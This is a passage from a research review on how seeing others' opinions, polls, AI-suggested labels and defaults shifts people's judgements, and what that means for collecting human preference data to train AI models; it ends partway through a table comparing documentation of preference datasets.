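Ratings may also not reflect changes in people's reasons. Urano and Thompson (2025), in *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*, asked people to write evaluations of photographs, in some cases after reading another participant's evaluation. The new evaluations resembled the earlier ones in sentiment and detail, and people who had read the same evaluation mentioned more of the same details. But their numerical ratings varied as much as those of people who had read nothing. A developer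 who collects written justifications, as OpenAI did, could mistake borrowed details for reasons people had thought of independently.

Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*, used inkblots because no interpretation of an inkblot is correct. They asked 300 Americans to look at ten inkblots and choose one of four descriptions for each, such as "map" or "flower". Participants also rated their confidence and wrote a comment to explain each choice. Two weeks later, 242 of them returned and answered again under one of four conditions:

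| What participants saw the second time | Effect on their answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Baseline for comparison |
| Their own earlier comment | They changed their answers less often |
| Five comments in favour of the most popular description | Odds of choosing it were 2.37 times as high |
| Five comments in favour of the second most popular description | Odds of choosing it were 4.34 times as high |

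An odds ratio of 4.34 would turn an even chance into a chance of about 81%. On seven of the ten inkblots, the comments for the second most popular description reversed the order of the top two. People who had been more confident the first time were less likely to change their choice. The comments gave reasons, and the researchers had selected them for quality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning what others chose from the effect of learning why. It does show that a good argument for one option can reorder a group's preferences when nobody has argued for the others.

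### Political opinions

People often already have opinions about political questions, unlike questions about inkblots. In the winter of 2011–12, researchers asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, more free trade agreements and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, respondents saw a figure for national support and answered again. The researchers had picked each figure at random between 20% and 80%, and told respondents the true figures at the end.

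Increasing the figure from 20% to 80% raised respondents' own support by about 8 points out of 100. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade. For the other two policies it was 6.3 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance with so few respondents. Opinions on free trade did not divide by party, and more respondents began near the middle of the scale on that issue. The researchers' statistical model implies that the same increase would move someone who started at 50 by about 19 points but barely move someone who started at 0 or 100.

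The researchers describe three ways a poll might change opinions. The first two are normative and informational influence. The third is that people who expect one side to win may switch to it, because holding a view that conflicts with the likely outcome is uncomfortable. The experiment did not test which of these occurred. The third seems more relevant to a public vote on an AI model's constitution, where some statements win and others lose, than to annotation, where annotators seldom learn of any result.

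A unanimous group in the same room seems to have a much larger effect than a poll. Franzen and Mader's participants followed the line task with five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, which they again answered after hearing most of the actors. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the actors said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

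That figure overstates the shift from a blind answer, because the two groups were pressured in opposite directions and no group answered alone. If the two pressures were equally strong, each would account for about 19 points. Franzen and Mader also describe a small experiment from the 1950s, by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, in which some people answered alone. Of those people, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people under group pressure, even though the answers were anonymous.

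Holder and Bearfield (2023), in *Polarizing Political Polls*, studied how charts of public opinion affect people's views. They recruited paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Their first experiment had 927 participants and used realistic charts about gun policy. Conservative-leaning moderates who saw the parties' positions became more supportive of conservative policies. The most conservative participants became more supportive of liberal policies, perhaps because their own views were more extreme than those the chart showed for Republicans.

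In the second experiment, 1,212 people gave their views on five less familiar policies, such as allowing individuals to import prescription drugs from Canada. The charts showed invented figures. Compared with people who saw no figures, participants' support was 4.9 points lower on a 100-point scale when a chart showed that their own party opposed a policy, and 3.2 points lower when it showed that US adults as a whole opposed it.

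Party charts also widened the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning participants. The average gap was 11.7 points without peer information, 15.1 points when participants read a sentence naming the party that favoured the policy, and 19.8 points when they saw a chart of each party's level of support. The chart of national opinion did not change the gap detectably. In a third experiment, with 750 people, Holder and Bearfield added hundreds of dots for individual opinions, hoping that the overlap between the parties would reduce the division, but the gap was 12.9 points wider than without a chart.

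A group chart could therefore affect a vote on AI rules in ways that a single total might not. In a vote like the one in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a statement just above the cut-off would fail if a chart led a few members of one group to withdraw their agreement. However, Polis shows groups as clusters of dots without party names, and people may feel less loyalty to these groups than to a party.

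Holder and Bearfield chose unfamiliar policies for their later experiments because they expected opinions on them to be less fixed. Farjam and Loxbo (2024), in *Social conformity or attitude persistence?*, instead picked seven of the most contentious issues in American politics and had participants donate money to organisations on either side. After seeing polls, ideologically moderate people abandoned minority positions for majority ones, whatever the issue. People with extreme views mostly kept theirs. The polls also made people with minority views less likely to take part. If respondents can pass or leave early when their preferences are collected, this would make the majority look larger even if nobody had changed their mind.

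### Underdog effects

When a poll shows who is leading, some people move towards the leader, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect, and others move away, which they call an underdog effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) explain that the two effects can cancel out in the vote totals. They followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. A month beforehand, 64.1% intended to vote for one of the two leading parties, and 62.8% did. The total changed little even though about 17% of voters switched between leading and smaller parties. Of the leading parties' supporters, 14.4% switched to a smaller party, while 22.1% of the smaller parties' supporters switched to a leading one.

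These voters may have switched for reasons unrelated to the polls, so Lammers and colleagues looked at who switched. Voters who did worse on a quiz about Polish politics were slightly more likely to move to a leading party, and voters who cared more about equality were slightly more likely to move to a smaller one. Voters' need to belong predicted neither kind of switch, which counts against the idea that people join a bandwagon mainly to be on the winning side.

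The researchers then ran two experiments with about 200 people each, one in the United States and one in Europe. Participants imagined electing a board member and learned that either 90% or 10% of other voters supported their candidate. Some had to imagine that they had half forgotten the details of the election, and others that they thought it fair for both candidates to have a say in decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans with a trailing candidate rated their likelihood of switching at 4.02 when they imagined forgetting and 2.92 when they imagined valuing fairness. Those with a leading candidate rated it at 2.36 and 3.57. The European results were in the same direction, but the underdog effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. Telling people to imagine a motive is an artificial way to produce one, so these results are best read as support for the Polish findings.

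Studies of real elections differ on whether seeing early results or polls moves more voters towards the leaders or towards those trailing. Lammers and colleagues cite a study from Brazil, where technical faults led some people to vote after the first results were public, and these late voters favoured the leaders. They also cite one from India, where trailing parties did better in places that allowed polls to be published.

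If the totals stay the same after an organiser displays a tally, the organiser can't conclude that the tally had no effect. Some people may have moved towards the majority while as many others moved away, and the organiser could detect this only by comparing each person's answers before and after.

### Moral judgements

Many people regard their moral views as part of who they are, so they might be expected to keep to them when others disagree. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) tested this by adapting Asch's method to Zoom video calls. Half of the 120 adults in the study answered a series of moral dilemmas alone. The other half each joined a call with four actors, who answered aloud first. On eight of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. The table shows six of these eight.

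| Is it acceptable to… | Actors' answer | "Yes" when alone | "Yes" after hearing the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop a police partner from torturing a suspect over stolen paintings? | No | 77% | 63% |
| shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 68% | 57% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing? | No | 78% | 62% |
| stop a waiter from serving a dish that would kill a tyrant? | Yes | 60% | 68% |
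| interrupt a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two others from nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% |
| take a healthy patient's organs to save five others? | Yes | 0% | 15% |

Participants' answers moved towards the actors' answers on all eight dilemmas, by an average of about 14 points. The difference was statistically significant on four of them, including the last two in the table. Nobody who answered alone approved of killing a healthy patient for his organs, but 15% did after four strangers had approved. The researchers did not ask these people for their private views, so some may have approved only to avoid an argument.

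It is less clear whether the effect needs a live audience. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues review earlier studies and find conflicting results. In one, participants conformed when they heard others answer moral questions aloud, but not when they read the answers on a computer screen and responded digitally. In several others, written figures changed people's judgements, such as a statement that 70% of people found an act moral. An annotation tool would present peer information in writing, so this disagreement matters more for AI training than the size of the effect on Zoom.

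In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 participants recruited through a Polish university read 20 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a man talking loudly on the phone in a cinema. They judged privately whether the person in each one was mainly good or mainly bad. At least two weeks later, each participant answered again in a room with three actors, who always contradicted the participant's earlier answer. Participants changed their answers 43% of the time, less often when the behaviour harmed someone (32%) than when it was unfair (52%).

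In a second study, 138 participants from a British university faced three avatars in virtual reality. They changed their answers 30% of the time when they believed people controlled the avatars, and 26% when they believed AI did. This difference could be due to chance.

Neither study had a control group that answered twice without pressure, so the figures include an unknown number of people who would have changed their answers anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who chose between the same replies again three days later reversed 32% of their choices, with no group present. Moral judgements may be steadier. On one description, only 7 of Bocian and colleagues' 103 Polish participants changed their answer. But the similar results for human and AI avatars could mean either that both groups influenced people or that neither had much effect.

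Researchers also disagree about whether some moral majorities are more persuasive than others. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment in which people conformed strongly to majorities who thought an act was wrong regardless of its results, and less to majorities who judged it by its results. One proposed explanation is that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to benefit others. The Zoom experiment shows no such pattern. In its four dilemmas about directly harming someone, answers moved by 11 and 16 points when the actors opposed the harm, and by 15 and 17 points when they accepted it.

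Learning what most others did can also change what people think is acceptable. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Inference in Social Influence* reviews an experiment in which participants who learned that most others had cheated on a test inferred that people approved of cheating, and said they would be more likely to cheat too. The inference was much weaker for fashion choices, such as wearing socks with sandals. This could affect votes on rules for AI behaviour, because respondents who see 80% support for a rule may infer that decent people support it.

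### What makes the shift larger or smaller

The studies measure shifts in different ways, but two of them can be compared. In the poll experiment, raising the displayed figure by 60 points raised people's own support by 8 points, or about 0.14 points for each point displayed. The corresponding figure for abstract paintings is the weight of about 0.54. The comparison is loose because a percentage of supporters is not the same kind of quantity as an average rating. Still, a larger effect for paintings makes sense, because few people have an opinion about an abstract painting before they see it, whereas most Americans had heard arguments about Afghanistan. An annotator who compares the tone of two new replies is probably closer to the people rating paintings, and one who judges a reply about abortion is closer to the people answering the poll.

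However, the subject of a question is a poor guide to how far people will move. Positive votes attracted more positive votes on political stories but not on economic ones, and moderates followed the polls even on the most divisive issues. The strength of a person's existing view is a better guide. People with middling views moved furthest in the poll experiment, confident people moved least on the inkblots, and people at the ideological extremes resisted in Farjam and Loxbo's study. The researchers measured the strength of these views rather than assigning it at random, so something else about people with strong views might explain the pattern, although it appears in three quite different settings.

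If the pattern holds for annotation, telling annotators what others chose would affect the closest comparisons most, and the data could show strong agreement on pairs that people had disagreed about.

The effect of seeing other people's opinions also depends on whose opinions they are. Holder and Bearfield's charts had a somewhat larger effect when they showed the views of a participant's own party rather than the whole country, although the researchers did not test that difference directly. On the news site, the effect of earlier votes depended on whether the comments came from a user's friends or enemies. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a version of Asch's experiment with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who conformed more when the majority came from their own group. When annotators are told only what "other annotators" chose, the effect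 may depend on whether they picture experienced colleagues or strangers rushing through the work.

There is little evidence on how long the changes last. The inflated scores on the news site persisted, but they were totals from many users, and a total can stay high after individual voters have forgotten the comment. In the other experiments, researchers recorded people's answers while the peer information was in view or soon afterwards, and did not ask again later in private. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) cites one experiment in which participants' political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously opposed them. Without more tests of this kind, it is hard to say how much of a typical shift is private acceptance rather than public compliance.

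### Why paid annotators may respond differently

Many of these participants were paid online workers, as many annotators are. But they gave opinions on only a handful of questions, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Annotators may judge hundreds of pairs under written guidelines, for an employer who can check their answers and stop giving them work.

Researchers have tested how pay affects conformity mostly with questions that have correct answers, and the results are mixed. Franzen and Mader's payments reduced conformity in judgements about lines. They also describe an eyewitness experiment with 90 people, in which a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another study they review, 391 workers on Mechanical Turk answered 60 trivia questions after being shown the most popular answer to each, and offering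 up to $3 for a correct answer made them choose the popular answer more often. People who want to be right have more reason to rely on others' answers about an obscure fact than about a line they can see for themselves.

Comparing two long replies is often hard, so paying annotators for accuracy might make them rely more on the majority. But an annotator who sees peer information hundreds of times has a chance to learn when it is unreliable, unlike a participant in a single session.

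None of these researchers paid people for matching the majority, so their experiments are least informative about annotators whose employer checks their labels against the majority's.

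## Experiments on annotators who see others' labels, suggestions or defaults

Several experiments have recruited crowd workers, such as those on Mechanical Turk. Their situation is closer to an annotator's than that of a voter or a student in a laboratory. In some experiments, workers saw what other workers had chosen. In others, they saw labels that an AI model had suggested. These aren't peer information, but they can change the data in a similar way.

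### Other workers' choices

In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) gave workers ten questions from an online forum for people learning English, such as how "nope" differs from "no". For each question, workers chose the most correct of two or eight answers written by forum users. For 270 workers, the answers appeared in random order with no scores. Another 228 saw the answers listed from highest to lowest score and were told that each score was the number of people who had chosen that answer. The scores were actually random numbers.

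When there were two answers, workers who saw scores chose the top one 58% of the time, while workers who saw no scores chose it less than half the time. But the size of the score made no detectable difference once the researchers took an answer's position into account. The top answer always had the highest score, so workers could still have been influenced by which answer was ahead, but they cared little about the size of its lead. Burghardt and colleagues mention early results from further experiments that separated score from position, in which popularity alone again had a minimal effect.

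An answer's position can affect votes even without any scores. In 2009 Stack Exchange, the company that runs the forum, began listing tied answers in random order instead of from oldest to newest. Before the change, the older of two tied answers was always listed first and was up to 30% more likely to win a vote. An annotation tool that sorts replies by popularity therefore adds the effect of order to any effect of the vote count.

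*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) reports a second experiment, which used questions with exact answers, such as how many dots a picture contained. About 600 workers wrote down their own guesses. Nearly 1,200 others chose between two randomly generated answers, and half of them saw the first answer labeled as the most popular. Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it. They received the same pay whether or not they were right.

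The researchers fitted a formula to these choices:

P(first answer) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Here r is the chance that a worker picks at random, p is the chance that she otherwise takes the first answer regardless of its quality, and s is the share of people whose own guess is closer to the first answer. Because the answers were in random order, s averages 0.5. If nobody picks at random, the two percentages imply that p was 0.04 without the label and 0.18 with it. The label therefore led about 14 more workers in every 100 to take the first answer regardless of its quality. Half of them would have chosen it anyway, so its share rose by only seven points.

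A shift of this size can change the winner when the options are close. Suppose 40% of workers would choose an answer on its merits. If it were labelled "most popular", about 51% would choose it (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.4). In simulations based on the formula, ranking by popularity reliably brought the better answer to the top only when it was better by a large enough margin. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern in the experiments they reanalysed.

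Judging whether a document is relevant to a search resembles judging a chatbot's reply more than counting dots does. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) tested several biases on this task. According to the summary in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), the biases that occurred included the influence of fellow workers' answers. Eickhoff reports that when task designs ignored such biases, the labels were significantly worse, and so were the search-system rankings based on them.

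Herding can also be useful, depending on the purpose of the votes. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016) compared people who voted on explanations of course material one after another with people who voted independently. In an art course, sequential voters concentrated their votes on fewer explanations, which the researchers suggest helped the group find good ones more efficiently. That concentration benefits a website that needs one good explanation, but training a reward model requires an accurate measure of how many people prefer each reply, and concentrated votes exaggerate the differences in support.

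### Workers who discuss a task in pairs

In the experiments so far, workers learned what others had chosen but not why. *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) let workers discuss their answers with a partner. Each worker did one of three tasks: telling huskies from malamutes in photographs (388 workers), reading number plates (382) or transcribing short audio clips (250). On some items, workers first answered without seeing anyone else's answer, then entered a chat room with a partner. They could see each other's answers and had two minutes to discuss them before giving a final answer. Each correct final answer earned a 10-cent bonus.

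On all three tasks, workers who discussed their answers with a partner gave more accurate final answers than workers who had no partner. On the dog photographs, a majority vote among people who worked alone was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% after discussion. Discussion corrected many wrong majorities, whereas in the theory of how majorities grow, seeing a tally tends to strengthen them.

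The workers' chat logs may show why. One worker thought a dog was a malamute because its face seemed broad, but changed her mind when her partner pointed out its small frame and the shape of its ears. Workers had a table of the differences between the two breeds, so they had evidence to discuss.

Knowing that a partner was waiting also made some workers more careful. On the dog photographs, those expecting a partner spent 21 seconds on their blind answer, compared with 16 seconds for people working alone. But expecting a partner clearly improved the blind answers only for audio clips, so most of the improvement came from the conversation stage. Ho and Yin did not include a group who saw a partner's answer without being able to chat, so their experiment can't separate the effect of hearing a partner's reasons from the effect of seeing the partner's answer.

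The benefit did not last when the same workers did similar tasks alone. They were no more accurate than people who had never had a partner. In a follow-up with questions about nutrition, workers' later solo answers improved only if an expert had given them feedback and the new questions involved related ideas.

An organiser who wants accurate labels could reasonably use paired discussion. But if the aim is to find out how many people hold a view, agreement between two partners who have talked is weaker evidence than agreement between two blind answers.

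### The missing experiment with AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some annotators to see how their peers voted on a pair of chatbot replies and compared their choices with those of annotators who didn't see the votes. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence, so without one, the earlier example of a percentage that moves 20 in every 100 annotators is only an illustration. In Burghardt's second experiment, the "most popular" label raised an answer's share by seven points, but the questions were about dots and shapes, and the labelled answer always appeared first.

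The effect on chatbot replies could be larger, because annotators often lack a firm view. It could also be smaller, because they can read both replies and notice faults regardless of which one is more popular.

The closest test used AI models in place of human annotators. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), researchers asked models to choose the better of two replies and added a claim that a certain percentage of people preferred one of them. Human annotators could be shown the same claim, but a model's reaction is a poor substitute for theirs, since the model has no employer to please and may have learned to respond to such claims quite differently.

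### Labels that a model suggests

The evidence on suggestions from AI models is much better. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Annotators read short excerpts, mostly from small-group conversations in New York about the Covid-19 pandemic and vaccination, and selected any themes that applied from a list of 20, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". The task is subjective, and agreement between people in a preliminary exercise was only low or medium.

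Five annotators labelled each of 200 excerpts in each of four conditions. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw the words "Suggested tags:" followed by labels from OpenAI's AI model GPT-4. A third saw the same labels after the words "Suggested tags from AI:". The fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form.

The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also applied. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

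| Annotators who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The group with highlighted labels had the highest figure in the last row, 38%. When the researchers repeated the text format with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, three of the five annotators accepted 65% of the labels.

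Researchers often use human labels to test a model, so annotators who follow its suggestions can make the model look more accurate than it is. A common measure is the F1 score. For a single theme, it is:

F1 = 2 × (excerpts labelled by both) / (excerpts labelled by the model + excerpts labelled by the annotators)

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose GPT-4 and the annotators each apply a theme to 20 excerpts, and 9 of these excerpts are the same. The score is 18/40, or 0.45. If annotators see GPT-4's suggestions and the overlap rises to 16, the score becomes 0.80, even though GPT-4's labels haven't changed.

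In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when the researchers used labels from the control group as the correct answers. It rose to 0.79 when they used labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. In the control group, a majority of annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to only four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With text suggestions, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second place. Someone studying why people get vaccinated could draw a different conclusion from each set of labels.

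It is hard to say which set is better. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and a suggestion may have reminded annotators of one they had overlooked. Annotators with suggestions reported understanding the task better, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group. They also spent longer on each excerpt, between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 seconds without, though they spent some of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

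However, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model scored against the control group. The two models may therefore apply the themes in a similar way that differs from how people apply them when working alone. If so, the suggestions did more than remind annotators of what they already thought.

Experiments on tasks with right and wrong answers have produced mixed results on whether suggestions improve annotators' work. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggested labels agreed with one another more often and were more accurate. They did not accept every suggestion, and the researchers examined which ones they had corrected. By contrast, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports that grammatical annotations were of lower quality when people edited a computer program's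 analysis of sentences than when they started from a human's work. A 1993 experiment had found that editing a program's output increased agreement between annotators. Higher agreement can therefore accompany either better or worse labels.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that expert annotators' labels for transcripts matched an AI model's 43.9% of the time when the experts worked without its suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw them. This experiment gives little support to Schroeder and colleagues' caution that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers.

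Training can have the same effect on annotators if it shows them the expected labels. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 people labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then looked at a reference set of labels and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. The researchers explain that the 92% measures how people responded to the reference and must not count as independent agreement. The same caution would apply if an AI company showed new annotators approved answers and then reported how well they agreed.

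### Whether the source matters

The annotators saw labels from GPT-4 rather than from other annotators, so a developer can't use the rise from 40% to more than 80% to estimate how far annotators would follow one another. Annotators may expect that a model knows either more or less than a stranger.

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. They rated the suggestions about as helpful as before and spent 78.8 seconds on each excerpt instead of 78. Majority agreement with GPT-4 was between 81% and 87% in every format, so disclosure changed it by at most six points. A developer can't solve the problem just by labelling suggestions as AI-generated.

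Attributing suggestions to a person might matter more than attributing them to AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged comments for faulty reasoning and rated how much they trusted the commenter. Average trust was 2.83 when they saw no source and 2.93 when the source was AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It was 3.69 when the source was human. This is consistent with the results of Schroeder and colleagues, who compared AI suggestions only with unattributed ones. Suggestions that appeared to come from fellow annotators might have been more persuasive, although trusting a commenter isn't the same as copying a label.

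People may also follow humans and AI for different reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) gave participants moral dilemmas and showed them answers from other people, from an AI, or from an AI that gave reasons. It measured how far participants' answers were from full conformity, so a lower number means more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with people, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave none. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

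Participants also wrote their answers on an individual form. In the group that heard from people, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. Much of the conformity to people was therefore public compliance, while those who followed the AI's reasoning mostly wrote what they had said aloud. A developer who collects only one answer from each annotator can't make this comparison.

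Several AI suggestions can put more pressure on a person than a single one. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from a panel of AI advisers relied more on the majority view when more of the advisers agreed. Larger panels did not steadily improve people's accuracy. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, but GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with unaided annotators.

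### Why defaults work

The highlighted labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment are similar to defaults. Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people accept defaults. An annotation tool might, for example, have already selected reply A, which tells the user with a sore knee to see a doctor.

The first explanation is effort. The annotator can accept A with one click, but to choose B she has to read both replies and change the selection. A default may also look like a recommendation, because she may assume that her employer selected A for a reason. Finally, the default gives her a reference point, so she may ask whether B is good enough to justify giving up A, which is a harder test for B than a fresh comparison.

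In the main meta-analysis of default effects, from 2019, Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson pooled 58 experiments with more than 73,000 participants. They found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. Defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

This average may not apply directly to annotation, because the effects varied widely between experiments, and the experiments covered decisions such as what to buy, not hundreds of similar judgements in a row. Published research may also exaggerate the effect. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger collection of experiments on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to favour positive results, they found no clear evidence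 that nudges worked on average. Their result for the category that includes defaults was inconclusive.

Even a weak default can distort preference data by turning inattentive answers from noise into an apparent preference. Suppose that 10 of 100 annotators aren't paying attention and the other 90 split evenly between two replies. If the inattentive annotators have to click something, they will probably split about evenly too, and the total will stay near 50 to 50. If reply A is already selected and they leave it alone, the total becomes 55 to 45. Ten percent is a realistic share of inattentive annotators, as those in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment failed 11.6% of the comprehension checks.

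### Influencing annotators on purpose

Some researchers want to influence annotators deliberately, to make their answers easier to interpret. Training a reward model requires assuming some rule by which people choose, and if people use a different rule, the model can learn the wrong rewards from their choices. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better description of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to persuade people to follow the assumed rule.

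They used a simple computer game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs one point, a coin is worth one point, and reaching the destination is worth 50. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers considered two main rules:

- Under the partial return rule, people tend to prefer the path on which the vehicle earns more points.
- Under the regret rule, people tend to prefer the path that wastes less of what the vehicle could still have earned with the best possible play.

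The two rules can give opposite predictions. Suppose that on one path the vehicle drives three squares away from the destination and picks up a coin, scoring −3 + 1 = −2. On the other, it drives three squares towards the destination and scores −3. The first path earns one more point, so under the points rule, the formula that converts score gaps into choices predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. But that path wastes three moves and requires three more to get back, losing six points to gain one. Its regret is 5 and the other path's is 0, so the regret rule predicts that more than 99% of people will prefer the second path. If people follow the regret rule but a reward model is trained on the points rule, the model could learn to score coins as something people dislike.

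The researchers tried three ways of encouraging people to follow each rule: showing the relevant number next to each path, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. For the last, they replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one about which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
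|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number for each path | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

People who learned to calculate regret in one game and then learned a second game reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The control group was also already close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

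Most of these changes also helped the researchers recover the game's true scoring from people's choices, as measured by how well a computer played using the scoring it had learned. Training people in the partial return rule was an exception. Their choices matched the rule more closely, but the computer played worse than it did with the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the scoring from partial returns, even when people's choices fit the rule.

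Rewording the question also had an unexpected effect in a version of the game with an element of chance. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider the expected result of each path. The question instead produced a statistically clear shift towards the regret rule. With only ten people per group, this result may not hold up, but it shows how hard it is to predict the effect of wording.

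The case for influencing people in this way depends on a distinction between what they want and how they report it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only the reporting. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. Two people who want the same things could therefore disagree about which of two gamblers did better if one judged the outcome and the other judged the decision. Telling them which to judge would remove the misunderstanding without changing their values. A developer can't avoid this choice, because every question has to be worded somehow.

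The researchers could check that people's goals stayed the same in the game because they had taught everyone the scoring, but nobody has a list of the points that people assign to chatbot replies. Annotators may choose the exercises for the sore knee when a developer asks which reply has better immediate outcomes, but choose the advice to see a doctor when asked which reply reflects better decision-making. If people construct their preferences while they answer, the two questions might lead them to form different preferences instead of measuring the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether answers are preferences at all before combining them, and a closer fit to an assumed rule can't establish that.

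Annotators can't be relied on to catch the problem, either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they did not notice when researchers swapped their choice for the opposite one.

A participant shown the numbers could also choose the path with the better one without looking at the paths, and her answer would then repeat the researchers' calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this version only as a demonstration, because a developer who already knew the numbers would have no need to ask. A developer can easily display the percentage of other annotators who chose each option, but this also gives the annotator an answer to copy. Annotators given training or clearer questions learn how to judge but still make the judgement themselves, so the argument for those methods does not extend to showing them others' choices.

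Whether a developer can legitimately influence annotators also depends on why it is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide. If a company hires people to apply a safety rule it has written, it can reasonably train them to apply it consistently and show them worked examples. If it wants evidence about which medical advice is safer, training may make each annotator more accurate, but showing them one another's answers makes their judgements less independent. If it asks people to decide how a chatbot should behave because the decision is properly theirs, steering their answers towards a rule it prefers takes part of that decision away from them.

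## What existing preference datasets and their documentation show

What annotators saw, and what they learned about the expected answers, partly determines which of Coyne's three roles they played. Annotators for the well-documented preference datasets do not appear to have seen a running tally of votes, but several projects gave them other clues to the expected answers through entry tests, worked examples or shared chat rooms.

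*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Two of the fullest accounts of this from AI companies are therefore more than four years old.

### What annotators saw

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors produced the data, partly by ranking four to nine replies to the same prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, usually called HH. Workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn.

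Two newer datasets come from research projects. For PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to AI models and rated the replies. For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 prompts helpfully. PluriHarms is a benchmark for testing safety models, not training data.

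| Dataset | Others' answers | Selection | Guidance on the expected answer | Chance to confer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | No display described | Test that measured agreement with researchers | Training and detailed instructions | Shared chat room; discussion of specific replies undocumented |
| HH (2022) | No display described; people judged replies in their own chats | Quality of workers' writing, not agreement | Workers mostly used their own intuitions | Shared Slack channel; discussion of specific replies undocumented |
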